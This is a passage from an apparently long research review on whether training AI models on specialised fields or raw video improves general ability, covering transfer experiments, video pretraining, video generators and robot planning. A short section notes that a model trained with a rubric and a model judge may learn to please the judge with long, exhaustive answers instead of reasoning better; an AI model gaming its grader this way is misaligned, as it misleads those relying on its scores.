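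An even simpler check on the office-task result would be to tell the base model to run tests before finishing, reuse existing functions and look for code that depends on whatever it changes. If those instructions produced most of the 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro, the transfer would consist mainly of good habits. Ritchie and colleagues think the training may have helped the model apply knowledge it got from pretraining, since office tasks can't have taught it how particular software projects work.

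Better use of existing skills is still transfer, and customers benefit from it just as much. But it couldn't replace general text for long, because it depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining, and once a model checks its work reliably, a second dataset that teaches checking adds little. Researchers could test whether the gains last by training a model on one field after another and measuring the improvement outside all of them at each stage. If each new field brings a similar gain, specialised data could keep improving general ability. If the gain shrinks quickly after the first two or three fields, later datasets will help mainly in their own fields, which would fit Hunt's suspicion that models are growing more specialised.

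Gains outside the field may only reflect overlap between training and test material. Some of that overlap comes from copied problems. Before training, Cheng and colleagues removed every problem in public mathematics collections that was contained word for word in another, which cut the total by 27 percent. This method misses problems repeated with different names or numbers. Other overlap is legitimate but easy to mistake for transfer. A finance test full of percentages partly tests arithmetic, so a model that improves on it after practising mathematics may have learned nothing about finance. Tests written after the training data was collected would remove most of the copying. To account for shared content, a researcher could supply every calculation and check whether the gain remains on the financial part of the question.

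### Fields without an automatic check

In mathematics and programming, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, which a checker catches. Training on these problems rewards the kind of careful reasoning that other fields also need. A legal memo or treatment plan has no such check, so developers use a rubric and a model as judge. The model being trained may learn to reason more carefully, or to write answers that the judge scores highly, such as long ones that mention every possible complication. Medicine and law also depend on particular facts and rules, and knowing the limitation period for a debt claim in one state won't help with a diagnosis.

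Noisy judging also reduces the supply of usable problems. Cheng and colleagues used a small model to judge answers to science questions. They didn't fully trust the model or the data, so they filtered strictly and kept 3,600 of 232,000 questions.

The first results from judged fields are better than this might suggest. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on medical tasks, using scoring rules that another model had written and then repaired. The trained model's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, rose from 14.3 to 24.6 percent. On PRBench Hard, which covers finance and law, it rose from 18.9 to 25.5 percent, with gains of 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. The ratio of transfer to in-field gain is 6.6 / 10.3, or 0.64, well above the 0.36 for mathematics without ACPBench. With the unrepaired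 scoring rules, the gain on PRBench Hard was only 1.2 points, so the quality of the rules evidently makes a large difference.

However, all of those tests also use rubrics, so a model that had simply learned to cover more of the points rubrics tend to list would improve on every one of them. The gain might then reflect only that habit, which has some value because thoroughness matters in real advice too, but much less than better judgement in finance would. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) takes a model trained on open-ended tasks, tests it on other kinds of benchmark, including mathematics and code editing, and finds scores stable or modestly higher. This is stronger evidence against serious forgetting than for a general gain.

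An experiment could separate the effect of the field from the effect of the checking by training four copies of one model.

| Field | Exact check | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs that must pass hidden tests | The same programs, with a judge reading them and no tests |
| Medicine | Doses and risk scores with one right answer | Treatment plans for the same patients |

The tasks would need to be about equally hard for the base model, and all four copies would get the same number of attempts. A fifth copy would practise on the same tasks with random rewards, to show how much ability any practice brings out. Every copy would then take tests in unrelated fields such as accounting and contract law. Some tests would have exact answers. Human experts would grade the answers to the rest without knowing which copy wrote them, so that no copy could score higher by pleasing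 a model judge.

If exact checks improve transfer, the copies trained with them should transfer more than those trained with a judge, in both software and medicine. If the long chains of dependent steps in software improve transfer, both software copies should transfer more than the medical ones, however their work is scored. A key result would be a medical copy, trained with a judge, that improves at contract law in the opinion of human lawyers. The expectation that specialised data will replace general text depends on that result, but DePue's field-by-field programme does not.

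## Whether video improves language and reasoning

Raw video gives a cleaner test of transfer than specialised data does, because its frames contain little writing beyond signs, slides and subtitles. If a model got better at law or algebra after training on them, overlap between the training data and the test questions would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers at Meta and several universities have run two controlled experiments, one with models trained from scratch and one with an already trained language model. In both, training on video did little harm to language ability but produced no convincing gain.

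### Half a trillion tokens of text, with and without video

Tong and colleagues trained from scratch because most developers attach an image encoder to a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from pictures and what it had already learned from text. Their standard model used 1.5 billion parameters for each token. It learned text by predicting the next token, and video by removing noise from encoded frames, given the earlier frames. Each frame used 256 visual tokens, and the total loss was the text loss plus three times the picture loss.

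Tong and colleagues trained every model on 520 billion tokens of web text. They trained one on this text alone and gave each of the others about 520 billion additional tokens of raw video, captioned images, or a mixture that included both. They then measured perplexity on two sets of unseen text. One set came from the same web collection as the training text, and the other was a private collection of notes that resembled the training text less.

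The model with raw video predicted the familiar web text slightly better than the text-only model did, but it predicted the notes slightly worse. Captioned images worsened prediction the most on both sets, even though they were the only addition with ordinary text. Tong and colleagues suspect the captions are responsible because they don't read like web pages. They found that model-written captions were further from web text than captions people had posted with their pictures. If they are right, uncaptioned video may be a better choice than captioned images for a developer who wants to protect a model's language ability.

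The model with video trained on twice as many tokens as the text-only model. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding video and the computing power to process it, but not whether video is the best use of that power. A developer could instead train on the same text a second time. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, a second pass would help nearly as much as new text, and the corrected version of Hoffmann's law then predicts that it would lower the loss by about 0.02, or perplexity by 2 percent. Tong and colleagues describe the effect of video on text as minimal, but without a text-only model trained for two passes, we can't tell whether video did better or worse than repetition would have.

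The same paper compares models trained with equal computing power, about 10^21 operations. A dense model trained on text and pictures reached a perplexity of 13.3 on the web text, against 13.6 for text alone, and 23.7 against 23.8 on the notes. If that budget also covers the visual tokens, the mixed model did this with less text, which would be impressive. But with a mixture of experts, text alone did better on the web text, at 12.0 against 12.3 for the mixed model. The two differences on the web text are each about 0.02 in loss and point in opposite directions, so they give little reason to think that pictures either help or hurt.

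The design of the models may also limit how much video improves language. Each layer has an attention part, where a token draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Tong and colleagues let text and pictures share the attention part but gave each its own feed-forward parameters because this worked better, lowering text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 in one series of tests. If pictures taught the model much that was useful for language, one might expect sharing to help rather than hurt. The comparison isn't decisive, since separate parameters also make the whole model larger, but text and pictures seem to compete for the model's capacity more than pictures help with language.

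### A larger model with the same result

The two Meta experiments used small models. In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two models with 30 billion parameters each, about 3 billion of which are used for each token. One was trained only on text, and the other on the same text plus pictures, sound and video. They describe the two as matched in training schedule and computing power.

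On 13 tests of language, mathematics and programming, the mixed model scored higher on seven, lower on five and the same on one. Its average was 0.7 points higher, but half of that came from a single programming test, EvalPlus, where it scored 74.0, up from 69.7. On another programming test it scored a point lower. Xu and colleagues conclude that training on several media from early on can be done without harming language, but they saw no measurable gain in language from adding pictures or sound.

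This comparison doesn't isolate video, and it appears to rest on one training run for each model. Still, the extra media should have made a general gain easier to find. These results give no evidence that a benefit appears only in much larger models, though that is possible.

### Text helps with pictures more than pictures help with text

There is much better evidence that text improves image generation. Tong and colleagues trained 24 more models on combinations of text and captioned stock photographs, with up to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text to a fixed amount of picture data consistently improved the models' images. Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text barely changed text perplexity, which again improved slightly on web text and worsened slightly on the notes. The image generation tests use written instructions, which a model trained on more text is probably better at following.

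Xu and colleagues also report that text substantially improved their models' handling of pictures and sound. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found something similar at a later stage of training. Training on text-only problems raised the audio-visual reasoning score of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, sound and video, by 9.6 points, while its score on perception tests fell by about one point.

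The most encouraging result for video concerns questions about images. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual questions and answers, and three others on 20 billion tokens of these plus 80 billion tokens of either raw video, captioned images or plain text. All three beat the first model, despite training on a fifth as much visual question data.

Raw video contains no questions or answers, so this is a real benefit from unlabelled frames. But plain text helped too, so the benefit isn't specific to video. Repetition may also have handicapped the model trained only on visual questions. If the questions came from Cambrian-7M, the collection of about seven million examples that Tong and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, and each took 1,000 tokens with its image, 100 billion tokens would mean about 14 passes through the collection. More varied data may simply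 have been more useful than another pass over the same examples. The tests are also about pictures, so they don't measure whether video improves reasoning in subjects such as law or algebra.

### Predicting the next visual token

A developer who already has a good language model would rather add video to it than start again. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested adding video to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

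The method stays close to ordinary text training. An encoder turns each patch of a frame into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that into a list of 2,048 numbers, the format Qwen uses for word tokens. The software arranges these visual tokens row by row and frame by frame, so a clip becomes one long sequence. The language model processes the sequence up to some point, and a second small network turns its output into a prediction of the next visual token.

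These visual tokens don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so the model has to predict the numbers themselves. If *v* is the real token, *p* is the prediction and a clip has *n* tokens, training reduces

loss = 1/(n − 1) × Σ [1 − (p · v) / (‖p‖ × ‖v‖)]

with the sum running over every position after the first. (Predictions of the markers that separate rows don't count.) The expression in square brackets is the cosine distance, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction and ignores their lengths. For example, if the real token were (3, 4) and the prediction (4, 3), then p · v would be 24 and each length would be 5, so the distance would be 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. A prediction of (6, 8) would have a distance of zero.

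Training treats the real token as a fixed target, which helps prevent the collapse that LeCun's method also has to avoid. As in the bouncing ball example, the model has to make a single guess, but here it guesses an encoded patch, which may leave out some of the unpredictable detail.

Hwang and colleagues mid-trained Qwen3-1.7B on about seven million YouTube clips, without captions or other text. Each clip had 16 frames taken five seconds apart. The clips total 64.4 billion visual tokens, or about 155,000 hours of video. They then instruction-tuned the model on 3.9 million images with questions and answers. A second copy of the model received the same instruction tuning but no video training.

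### Better at pictures, less clearly at movement

The copy trained on video did better on all four video tests and all ten image tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of these tests and the average for each group.

| Test | Without video | With video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema, long videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint | 45.2 | 50.0 | 4.8 |
| NExT-QA, general questions about videos | 59.0 | 62.2 | 3.1 |
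| TempCompass, order and timing | 51.6 | 53.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of four video tests | 49.7 | 52.6 | 2.9 |
| ChartQA, charts | 43.8 | 52.0 | 8.2 |
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 32.1 | 38.6 | 6.4 |
| MathVista, mathematics with pictures | 58.2 | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| Average of ten image tests | 48.7 | 53.8 | 5.1 |

Scores improved more on still-image tests than on video tests, and the largest gains were on charts and documents, which can't be common in YouTube clips. Among the video tests, the smallest gain was on order and timing. This pattern is odd if the model was learning how the world moves. A simpler explanation is that it got better at using visual tokens of any kind. The other copy was trained on visual tokens only during instruction tuning, which used 3.2 billion tokens in total, about a twentieth of what the video supplied.

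The training task makes this explanation more likely. Frames five seconds apart miss most quick movements, and the model can predict most patches fairly well from the neighbouring patch without using the previous frame. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of frame order from the effect of seeing more pictures, and recommend repeating the training with shuffled frames.

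Nearly all the benefit came early in training. After 30 percent of the training, or 19.5 billion visual tokens, the image average had risen by 4.9 points and the video average by 3.1. Over the remaining 45 billion tokens, neither changed by more than half a point. With this recipe, about 47,000 hours of video were enough for nearly all of the gain, and people upload more than that to YouTube every two hours. If other recipes level off as quickly, the stock of online video matters much less than its size suggests. A larger model, longer clips or more frames per second might make the gains continue for longer, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test these.

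Hwang and colleagues tested whether captions would help. They had Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a much larger model, describe the frames, then trained versions of the small model to predict the caption of either the current frame or the next one, instead of the next visual token.

| What the model predicted | Video average | Image average | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no mid-training) | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 |
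| Caption of the current frame | 51.3 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| Caption of the next frame | 52.5 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| Next visual token, half the training | 52.4 | 53.8 | 48.3 |
| Next visual token, full training | 52.6 | 53.8 | 48.9 |

Hwang and colleagues use the row with half the training for a comparison at a similar budget. Predicting the next caption improved image results about as much as predicting the next visual token, so captions from a larger model brought no advantage that would justify generating them. Predicting the current caption barely changed the average image score. That model had also processed the frames, so exposure to pictures can't fully explain the gains, and having to predict what comes next may matter. A developer with a large video archive can therefore use the raw video without having another model describe it.

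### Why the higher text score proves little

The copy trained on video also averaged 48.9 on 14 text tests, compared with 48.0 for the copy that skipped it. This difference looks less like a small general gain from YouTube video when both copies are compared with the original Qwen3-1.7B, before any visual training.

| Test | Original model | Tuned without video | Tuned after video |
|---|---|---|---|
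| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 45.6 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning puzzles | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 18.0 | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 62.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| PIQA, everyday physical situations | 71.5 | 72.3 | 72.2 |
| MBPP, programming | 43.1 | 44.3 | 44.4 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |

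Both copies were worse than the model they started from. For the copy trained without video, the whole loss came from instruction tuning, which used only examples with images and badly damaged mathematics and reasoning. At most, video slightly reduced what the model lost during this tuning. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on visual tokens needs less adjustment when tuning begins.

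Even that is uncertain, because GSM8K and BBH account for 86 percent of the difference between the copies. Across the other 12 tests, the video copy leads by an average of only 0.14 points. BBH scores are also unstable. Hwang and colleagues report that instruction-tuning runs from the same starting model differed by 11.7 points on BBH, about twice the video copy's 5.5-point lead. A difference that large on one test changes the average across all 14 tests by 0.84 points, almost exactly the difference that seemed to favour video.

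PIQA is the most relevant test of the claim that text leaves out the physical world, and its questions can be answered without pictures. The video copy scored 0.2 points lower than the other. This result can't refute LeCun because the model is so small and the frames are so far apart, but it doesn't support him either.

The experiment does show that training on 64 billion tokens containing no text caused no lasting damage that the tests could detect. Training on one field can easily make a model forget others, so this result was far from guaranteed. It suggests that a developer who wants a model that understands pictures can add video with little apparent loss in the model's other abilities.

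### How much video training adds to video models

If a model learns little about movement from video, it is unlikely to learn much about anything else. *How Important are Videos for Training Video LLMs?* (Lydakis, Hermans and colleagues, 2025) used TVBench to measure how much models gained from their video training. TVBench is a multiple-choice test designed to make a model follow events over time, for example to say which way an object moves.

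They tested two existing models, each in a version trained only on text and images and a version trained further on real videos with captions and questions. They also trained the text-and-image versions further on artificial videos, with questions about the order of the scenes. They made these videos by stringing together unrelated photographs and repeating each one with slight shifts.

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2, 7 billion parameters |
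|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Text and images only | 45.6 | 50.5 |
| Text, images and real videos | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Text, images and artificial videos | 53.5 | 51.9 |

The image-only versions were trained on artificial videos for a single step, only to teach them the right answer format. Their advantage over guessing was still about 70 to 75 percent as large as that of the video versions. When Lydakis and colleagues shuffled the frames, every version's score fell to about 39 or 40, so even the models that had never seen a real video were using the order of the frames. Part of this ability may come from text, which describes many sequences of events.

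Sequences of shifted photographs did better than real videos for one model and closed some of the gap for the other, although the Qwen2 video version had trained on about 550,000 real videos. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the artificial videos, because they come from the best of several settings, which Lydakis and colleagues seem to have chosen by their scores on the same test. The image training also included scenes that look like some of the test videos. Lydakis and colleagues think current methods make poor use of video, because of the captions, the models or the training itself. Their models learned from captioned video, and a method that predicts raw frames might get more out of video.

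*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that models given only the question and the possible answers scored more than 20 points above chance on popular video tests, including one of the four that Hwang and colleagues used. Some of those models had never trained on an image. A higher score on such a test may therefore reflect better guessing from the wording, so researchers should check what each model scores without the video.

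### Where Sora 2's answers came from

One result seemed to show that a video model can learn to reason in language. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one at Meta, gave written problems to Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. They asked for a clip that shows a written solution and has a voice give the final answer. Sora 2's spoken answers were correct for 98.9 percent of a sample of school mathematics problems and 92 percent of a sample of harder ones. It did about as well when they changed the numbers in the problems, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

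The clips suggested another explanation, that the correct answers may often have come from somewhere other than the working shown. Tong, Mou and colleagues examined 115 clips in which both the written and the spoken answer were correct. Only 14 percent showed a fully correct solution, and in 43 percent the working was unreadable or wrong.

The likely source is a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands a user's short request into detailed instructions for the video model. People outside OpenAI can't turn off any rewriter Sora 2 uses, so Tong, Mou and colleagues tested Wan 2.5, another video generator, which lets users turn its rewriter on or off. The table gives the percentage of written answers in the last frame that were correct.

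| Test | Rewriter on | Rewriter off |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 74.1 | 0.0 |
| MMMU, university questions with images | 47.0 | 2.0 |

In Wan 2.5, the rewriter solved the problems and put the solutions into its instructions to the video model, which then drew them. We can only infer from Wan 2.5 that the same happened in Sora 2, though Sora 2's garbled working supports the inference. Sora 2's scores in mathematics are therefore not evidence that training on video produces reasoning in language.

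The same paper also reports results on visual puzzles, such as finding where a reflected ray of light will land. Sora 2 chose the right option in 40.2 percent of them when judged by the frames it drew, compared with 35.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of three language models from the same period. Sora 2's spoken answers to the same puzzles were right only 28 percent of the time, so drawing seems to have helped it find the answer. If so, the gain is real but limited to answers the model draws.

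### An experiment large enough to settle it

None of these experiments compares video with more passes through the same text at equal computing power, as a test of Dean's case for video would have to do. A developer could run this test by training four versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, all on the same trillion tokens of good web text.

| Version | Added to the trillion tokens of text |
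|---|---|
| Text once | Nothing |
| Text repeated | Three more passes through the same text |
| Video | Three trillion visual tokens of raw video |
| Shuffled frames | The same frames, in random order and mixed across videos |

The last three versions would use the same amount of computing power. Training should mix text and pictures throughout, so the model doesn't forget one while learning the other. The video should have no captions, and the model should receive it as raw pixels or through an encoder that has never trained on text. Ten frames a second would be enough to catch several moments of a glass falling. At that rate, with 256 tokens a frame, three trillion tokens would cover about 325,000 hours of video.

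Each version would need at least three training runs, because scores in the work of Hwang and colleagues varied a lot by chance. The developer should also test the models before any instruction tuning, which seems to have caused much of that variation. The tests should cover law, mathematics and programming, along with unpublished written questions about physical situations.

If a model trained with video beat one trained on repeated text in law and mathematics, the result would support Dean. A win only on the physical questions would support LeCun without showing a general gain. If the video model beat a model trained on one pass through the text but not one trained on four, video would help, but repeating the text would be the better choice. If shuffled frames worked as well as video, the model would have learned from the images rather than the movement, and a developer could use photographs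 instead.

A single run with four trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a quarter of what the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed. The whole set of runs would therefore take less compute than training that model three times, which any large developer could manage. The developer should repeat the comparison at two or three other sizes, because larger models seem to need relatively more visual data, and a result at eight billion parameters might not hold at a trillion. It should also test models that have already been trained on their text many times, because video that helps less than a fourth pass over the text might still help more than a fortieth.

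## Whether video teaches physical prediction and action

Training on video does little for a model's ability with text, but it could teach things that text rarely describes, such as how a tower of blocks falls or how to pick up a cup. Researchers test this by having a model predict the rest of a clip, or by using what it has learned to control a robot. Video models now predict familiar scenes well but often go wrong in unfamiliar ones. Video of people does help robots learn, though engineers usually have to first work out which movements the people made.

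### What Veo 3 can do on request

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, asked whether video models are becoming general-purpose the way language models did. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested Google's own video generator, Veo 3, and its predecessor, Veo 2. For each task, they gave the model a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second clip. They analysed 18,384 clips across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured more carefully.

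The physics tasks were all in the first group. Veo 3 made 12 clips for each task, showing things that burn, float or fall through air, and the researchers counted the successes. They treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is too generous for some tasks. An object in water either floats or sinks, so a model that had learned nothing about buoyancy might still get half its clips right.

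On the measured tasks, Veo 3 did well for a model without special training. With up to ten attempts, it scored 0.77 at tracing the edges of objects, against 0.90 for the best specialised program. It extracted the right number of animals from a picture up to 93 percent of the time, while Veo 2 did no better than chance. Veo 3 also solved 78 percent of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2. Google announced Veo 3 only about half a year after Veo 2.

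Allowing ten attempts raises these figures considerably. If every maze were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 14 percent of single attempts would also reach 78 percent within ten. The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern on its first attempt, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and 64 on random ones.

Like Wan 2.5, Veo has a prompt rewriter, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the rewriter probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, so Veo 3 probably solved those itself. They report no such check for the physics clips. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for video models in general. A model that generates a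 clip of a falling apple may have learned how apples fall, or may just be following a prompt that says the apple falls.

### Rolling balls at unfamiliar speeds

A more controlled experiment gives a much less favourable result. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated clips of coloured balls. The three sets of clips showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball moving sideways as it fell. Each generator had to continue a clip from its first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed. It received no text prompt that could supply the answer.

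In the first case, the law is that a ball moves the same distance from each frame to the next. A model that had learned this could apply it at any speed. Kang and colleagues therefore tested the generators on new clips with sizes and speeds inside the training range, and on others with values outside it. They measured the average difference between a ball's velocity in the generated clip and its velocity in the simulator.

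Inside the training range, the 310-million-parameter model, trained on 3 million clips of steady rolling, had an error of 0.012, nearly matching the 0.010 measured in the same way on the simulator's own clips. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. Increasing the largest model to 456 million parameters brought no improvement either.

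Kang and colleagues found better results when the parts of a scene were familiar but their combination was new. They used a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and knock into each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept ten for testing. People judged 67 percent of the generated test clips physically implausible when the training data had six combinations, and 10 percent when it had 60. The number of training clips also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so variety and volume may both have contributed.

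The errors suggest that the models were copying the closest training example. After training on fast balls rolling in both directions, a model shown a slow ball might reverse its direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square might turn it into a red ball. When features conflicted in such tests, models tended to preserve colour first, then size, then velocity, and shape last.

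These models were tiny and were trained only on the simulated clips. Millions of hours of real video include balls moving at almost every ordinary speed, so far fewer situations fall outside the range of a model trained on them. Kang and colleagues also tested only models that generate pictures, and a model that predicts representations, as LeCun prefers, might do better. But their experiments showed that a generator can predict motion almost perfectly in tests resembling its training data without learning the simple rule behind it. Convincing clips of familiar scenes are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned physics.

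*ACWM-Phys* (2026), a newer test, reports more mixed results. It tests whether a video model can predict what happens after an action, such as a push. The model accurately predicted the motion of pushed cubes, even in parts of the workspace it had not seen in training and with more cubes than before. It did much worse in unfamiliar scenes with soft objects, loose particles or machines with many moving joints. This suggests that some physical behaviour carries over to new scenes, at least for solid objects that keep their shape.

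### How a generator settles on an answer

Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that a video model may reason frame by frame, much as a language model works through a problem in words. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this is mostly wrong for diffusion models, which work on all the frames at once. At each noise-removal step, the researchers extracted the model's current guess at the finished clip and turned it into pictures.

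In a maze, the diffusion model's early guesses showed several faint routes, and later steps removed all but one. When an object rotated, the early guesses showed it blurred across several positions. This resembles the two faint balls that a model predicts when it has to average the possible bounces, except that the diffusion model later settles on one outcome. Wang, Cai and colleagues found this kind of exploration in 72 percent of the 200 examples they inspected.

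In a further test, replacing every frame with noise at a single step reduced the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step did much less damage. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the second case the model could recover the missing frame from its neighbours, while in the first no frames were intact. Most of the published examples also come from a model with extra training on reasoning videos, and ordinary generators showed much less exploration.

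If a video generator does work out the whole clip at once, the end can influence the beginning. In the real world, the way somebody throws a ball determines where it lands. A generator could instead fix the landing place early and draw a throw to match. This is not a problem for film-making, but a robot has to predict what a movement will do before making it.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta built *V-JEPA 2* to learn physical prediction and action from video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. As in the original V-JEPA, the model had to predict representations of hidden parts of a clip. This stage used no action labels.

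The encoder became good at recognising movement. On Something-Something, a test of identifying what somebody is doing to an object, it helped a small classifier reach 75.3 percent accuracy, or 77.3 percent at higher resolution. The best encoder trained on images reached 55.4 percent. Some of the advantage may come from the training data, because the researchers included clips from the same collection and chose YouTube scenes that resembled their tests. Careful selection of the YouTube clips raised the average score on six tests by 1.4 points. In a separate comparison, increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average by only 1 point.

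They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings from Droid, a public collection. The recordings include the position, angle and opening of the robot's gripper in each frame. The researchers computed each action as the change in these values from one frame to the next. The predictor learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from the encoding of the current frame and an action.

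To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a cup on a plate. The planner then looks for actions that minimise

‖P(actions, *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁

Here *z* is the encoding of the current camera image, *s* is the position of the gripper, P gives the predicted encoding after the actions, and *z*_goal is the encoding of the picture. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. For example, if the goal were (5, 2) and two possible actions led to (4, 2) and (3, 4), their distances from the goal would be 1 and 4, so the robot would take the first action.

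In the main tests, the planner tried 800 actions, kept the best, tried more actions close to those, and repeated this ten times. The robot carried out the chosen action, and the planner started again from the new camera image. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had been trained on over a million robot recordings and then trained further on Droid. The table shows success rates averaged over ten trials in each laboratory.

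| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The planner's results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but they depend heavily on the set-up. The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so these success rates are a poor measure of skill. In the longer task it received extra pictures of the intermediate stages, which probably helped. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well.

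The contribution of the million hours of video is also uncertain, because Octo differs from the planner in method as well as data. Assran and colleagues didn't report results for the same planner with an encoder that wasn't trained on video. They did test Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours, as a replacement world model. It failed every attempt to pick up and place an object, though it took four minutes to plan each action and could evaluate only a tenth as many possibilities. The additional video evidently didn't make up for Cosmos being less suited to planning.

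An older result suggests that video helps. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, describes R3M, an encoder trained on first-person video with text descriptions. Robots that used R3M succeeded over 20 percent more often than those whose vision was trained from scratch, and over 10 percent more often than those using standard image encoders. Part of that gain may come from the descriptions rather than the video.

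### Navigation from very little navigation data

Tong and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on a related task. They trained models to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next, given four earlier frames and a movement written as ordinary text. To test a model, they had it predict the frames for 120 possible routes and choose the route whose last frame looked most like a picture of the destination. They scored the chosen route by its distance from the correct path.

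One model was trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Doubling this to 100 billion made its routes moderately more accurate. Adding 50 billion tokens of raw video instead helped more, even though the video came with no record of anyone's movements. Ordinary text and captioned images also helped, but less than raw video.

A second experiment fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance was already competitive at 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens, and larger shares added very little. The model apparently learned most of what it needed from general data and needed only a small amount of navigation data to learn how written movements relate to changes in the picture.

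This is the strongest evidence that raw video can replace scarce data from a particular field, at least a visual one. It may exaggerate the benefit, because repeated data may have hurt the model trained only on navigation, as in the experiment with visual questions. Repetition seems likely because 100 billion tokens, at 256 per frame, is about 390 million frames, and research robots have probably recorded far fewer. Repetition would also explain why text, which contains no pictures, improved the routes too.

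The task is also mostly about how a scene changes when the camera moves. Nearly every video contains some camera movement, so YouTube has many relevant examples. But a robot fastening a button needs information that is much harder to get from a picture.

### What a camera doesn't record

Video doesn't record how hard a hand presses or the slight slip that makes a person tighten their grip. A hand holding an egg looks much like a hand holding a golf ball, but it presses far more gently. Video also doesn't record actions in the form a robot needs. An engineer can read a robot's joint positions from its logs, as Assran and colleagues did with the gripper, but no such log exists for a person washing dishes.

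Researchers can record some of this with gloves, headsets and special cameras, but only on a small scale. *ACE-Data-0* (2026) describes a trade-off between varied behaviour and complete physical records. Ego4D, a collection of everyday first-person video, contains 3,670 hours from 931 people, but *Ego Guidance* (2026) treats it as video without actions because it has no usable action labels. HOT3D tracks hands and objects precisely in 3D, but it contributed less than three hours to one recent robot dataset.

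When a video has no record of the actions, engineers try to infer them. One method estimates the position of the person's hand in each frame and converts it into a position for the robot's hand or gripper. *EXE* (2026) points out that this needs accurate estimates and manually designed rules for matching the person's body to the robot's.

Another method uses latent actions, in which a model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, then predicts the second frame from the first frame and that code. Similar movements tend to get similar codes, and a smaller set of robot recordings can then connect the codes to motor commands. This method doesn't require tracking hands, but a code may also describe something irrelevant, such as camera shake. *EXE* combines the two ideas by separating changes in position, which people and robots share, from movements that depend on a particular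 body.

Inferring the actions in human video can greatly raise a robot's success rate. *EgoEngine* (2026) converts first-person video into training data for robot hands, and claims to be the first to learn such hand control from this kind of video without demonstrations on a real robot. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), training directly on the human video gave a 3 percent success rate. Adding action inference raised this to 43 percent, and the full system reached 51 percent. The survey also warns that a movement that looks right may still be impossible for the robot to carry out.

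### Turning hands into grippers

In *Ego2Robot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) produced 18,561 hours of robot training data from about 1,940 hours of first-person video. They describe this as the largest conversion of its kind so far.

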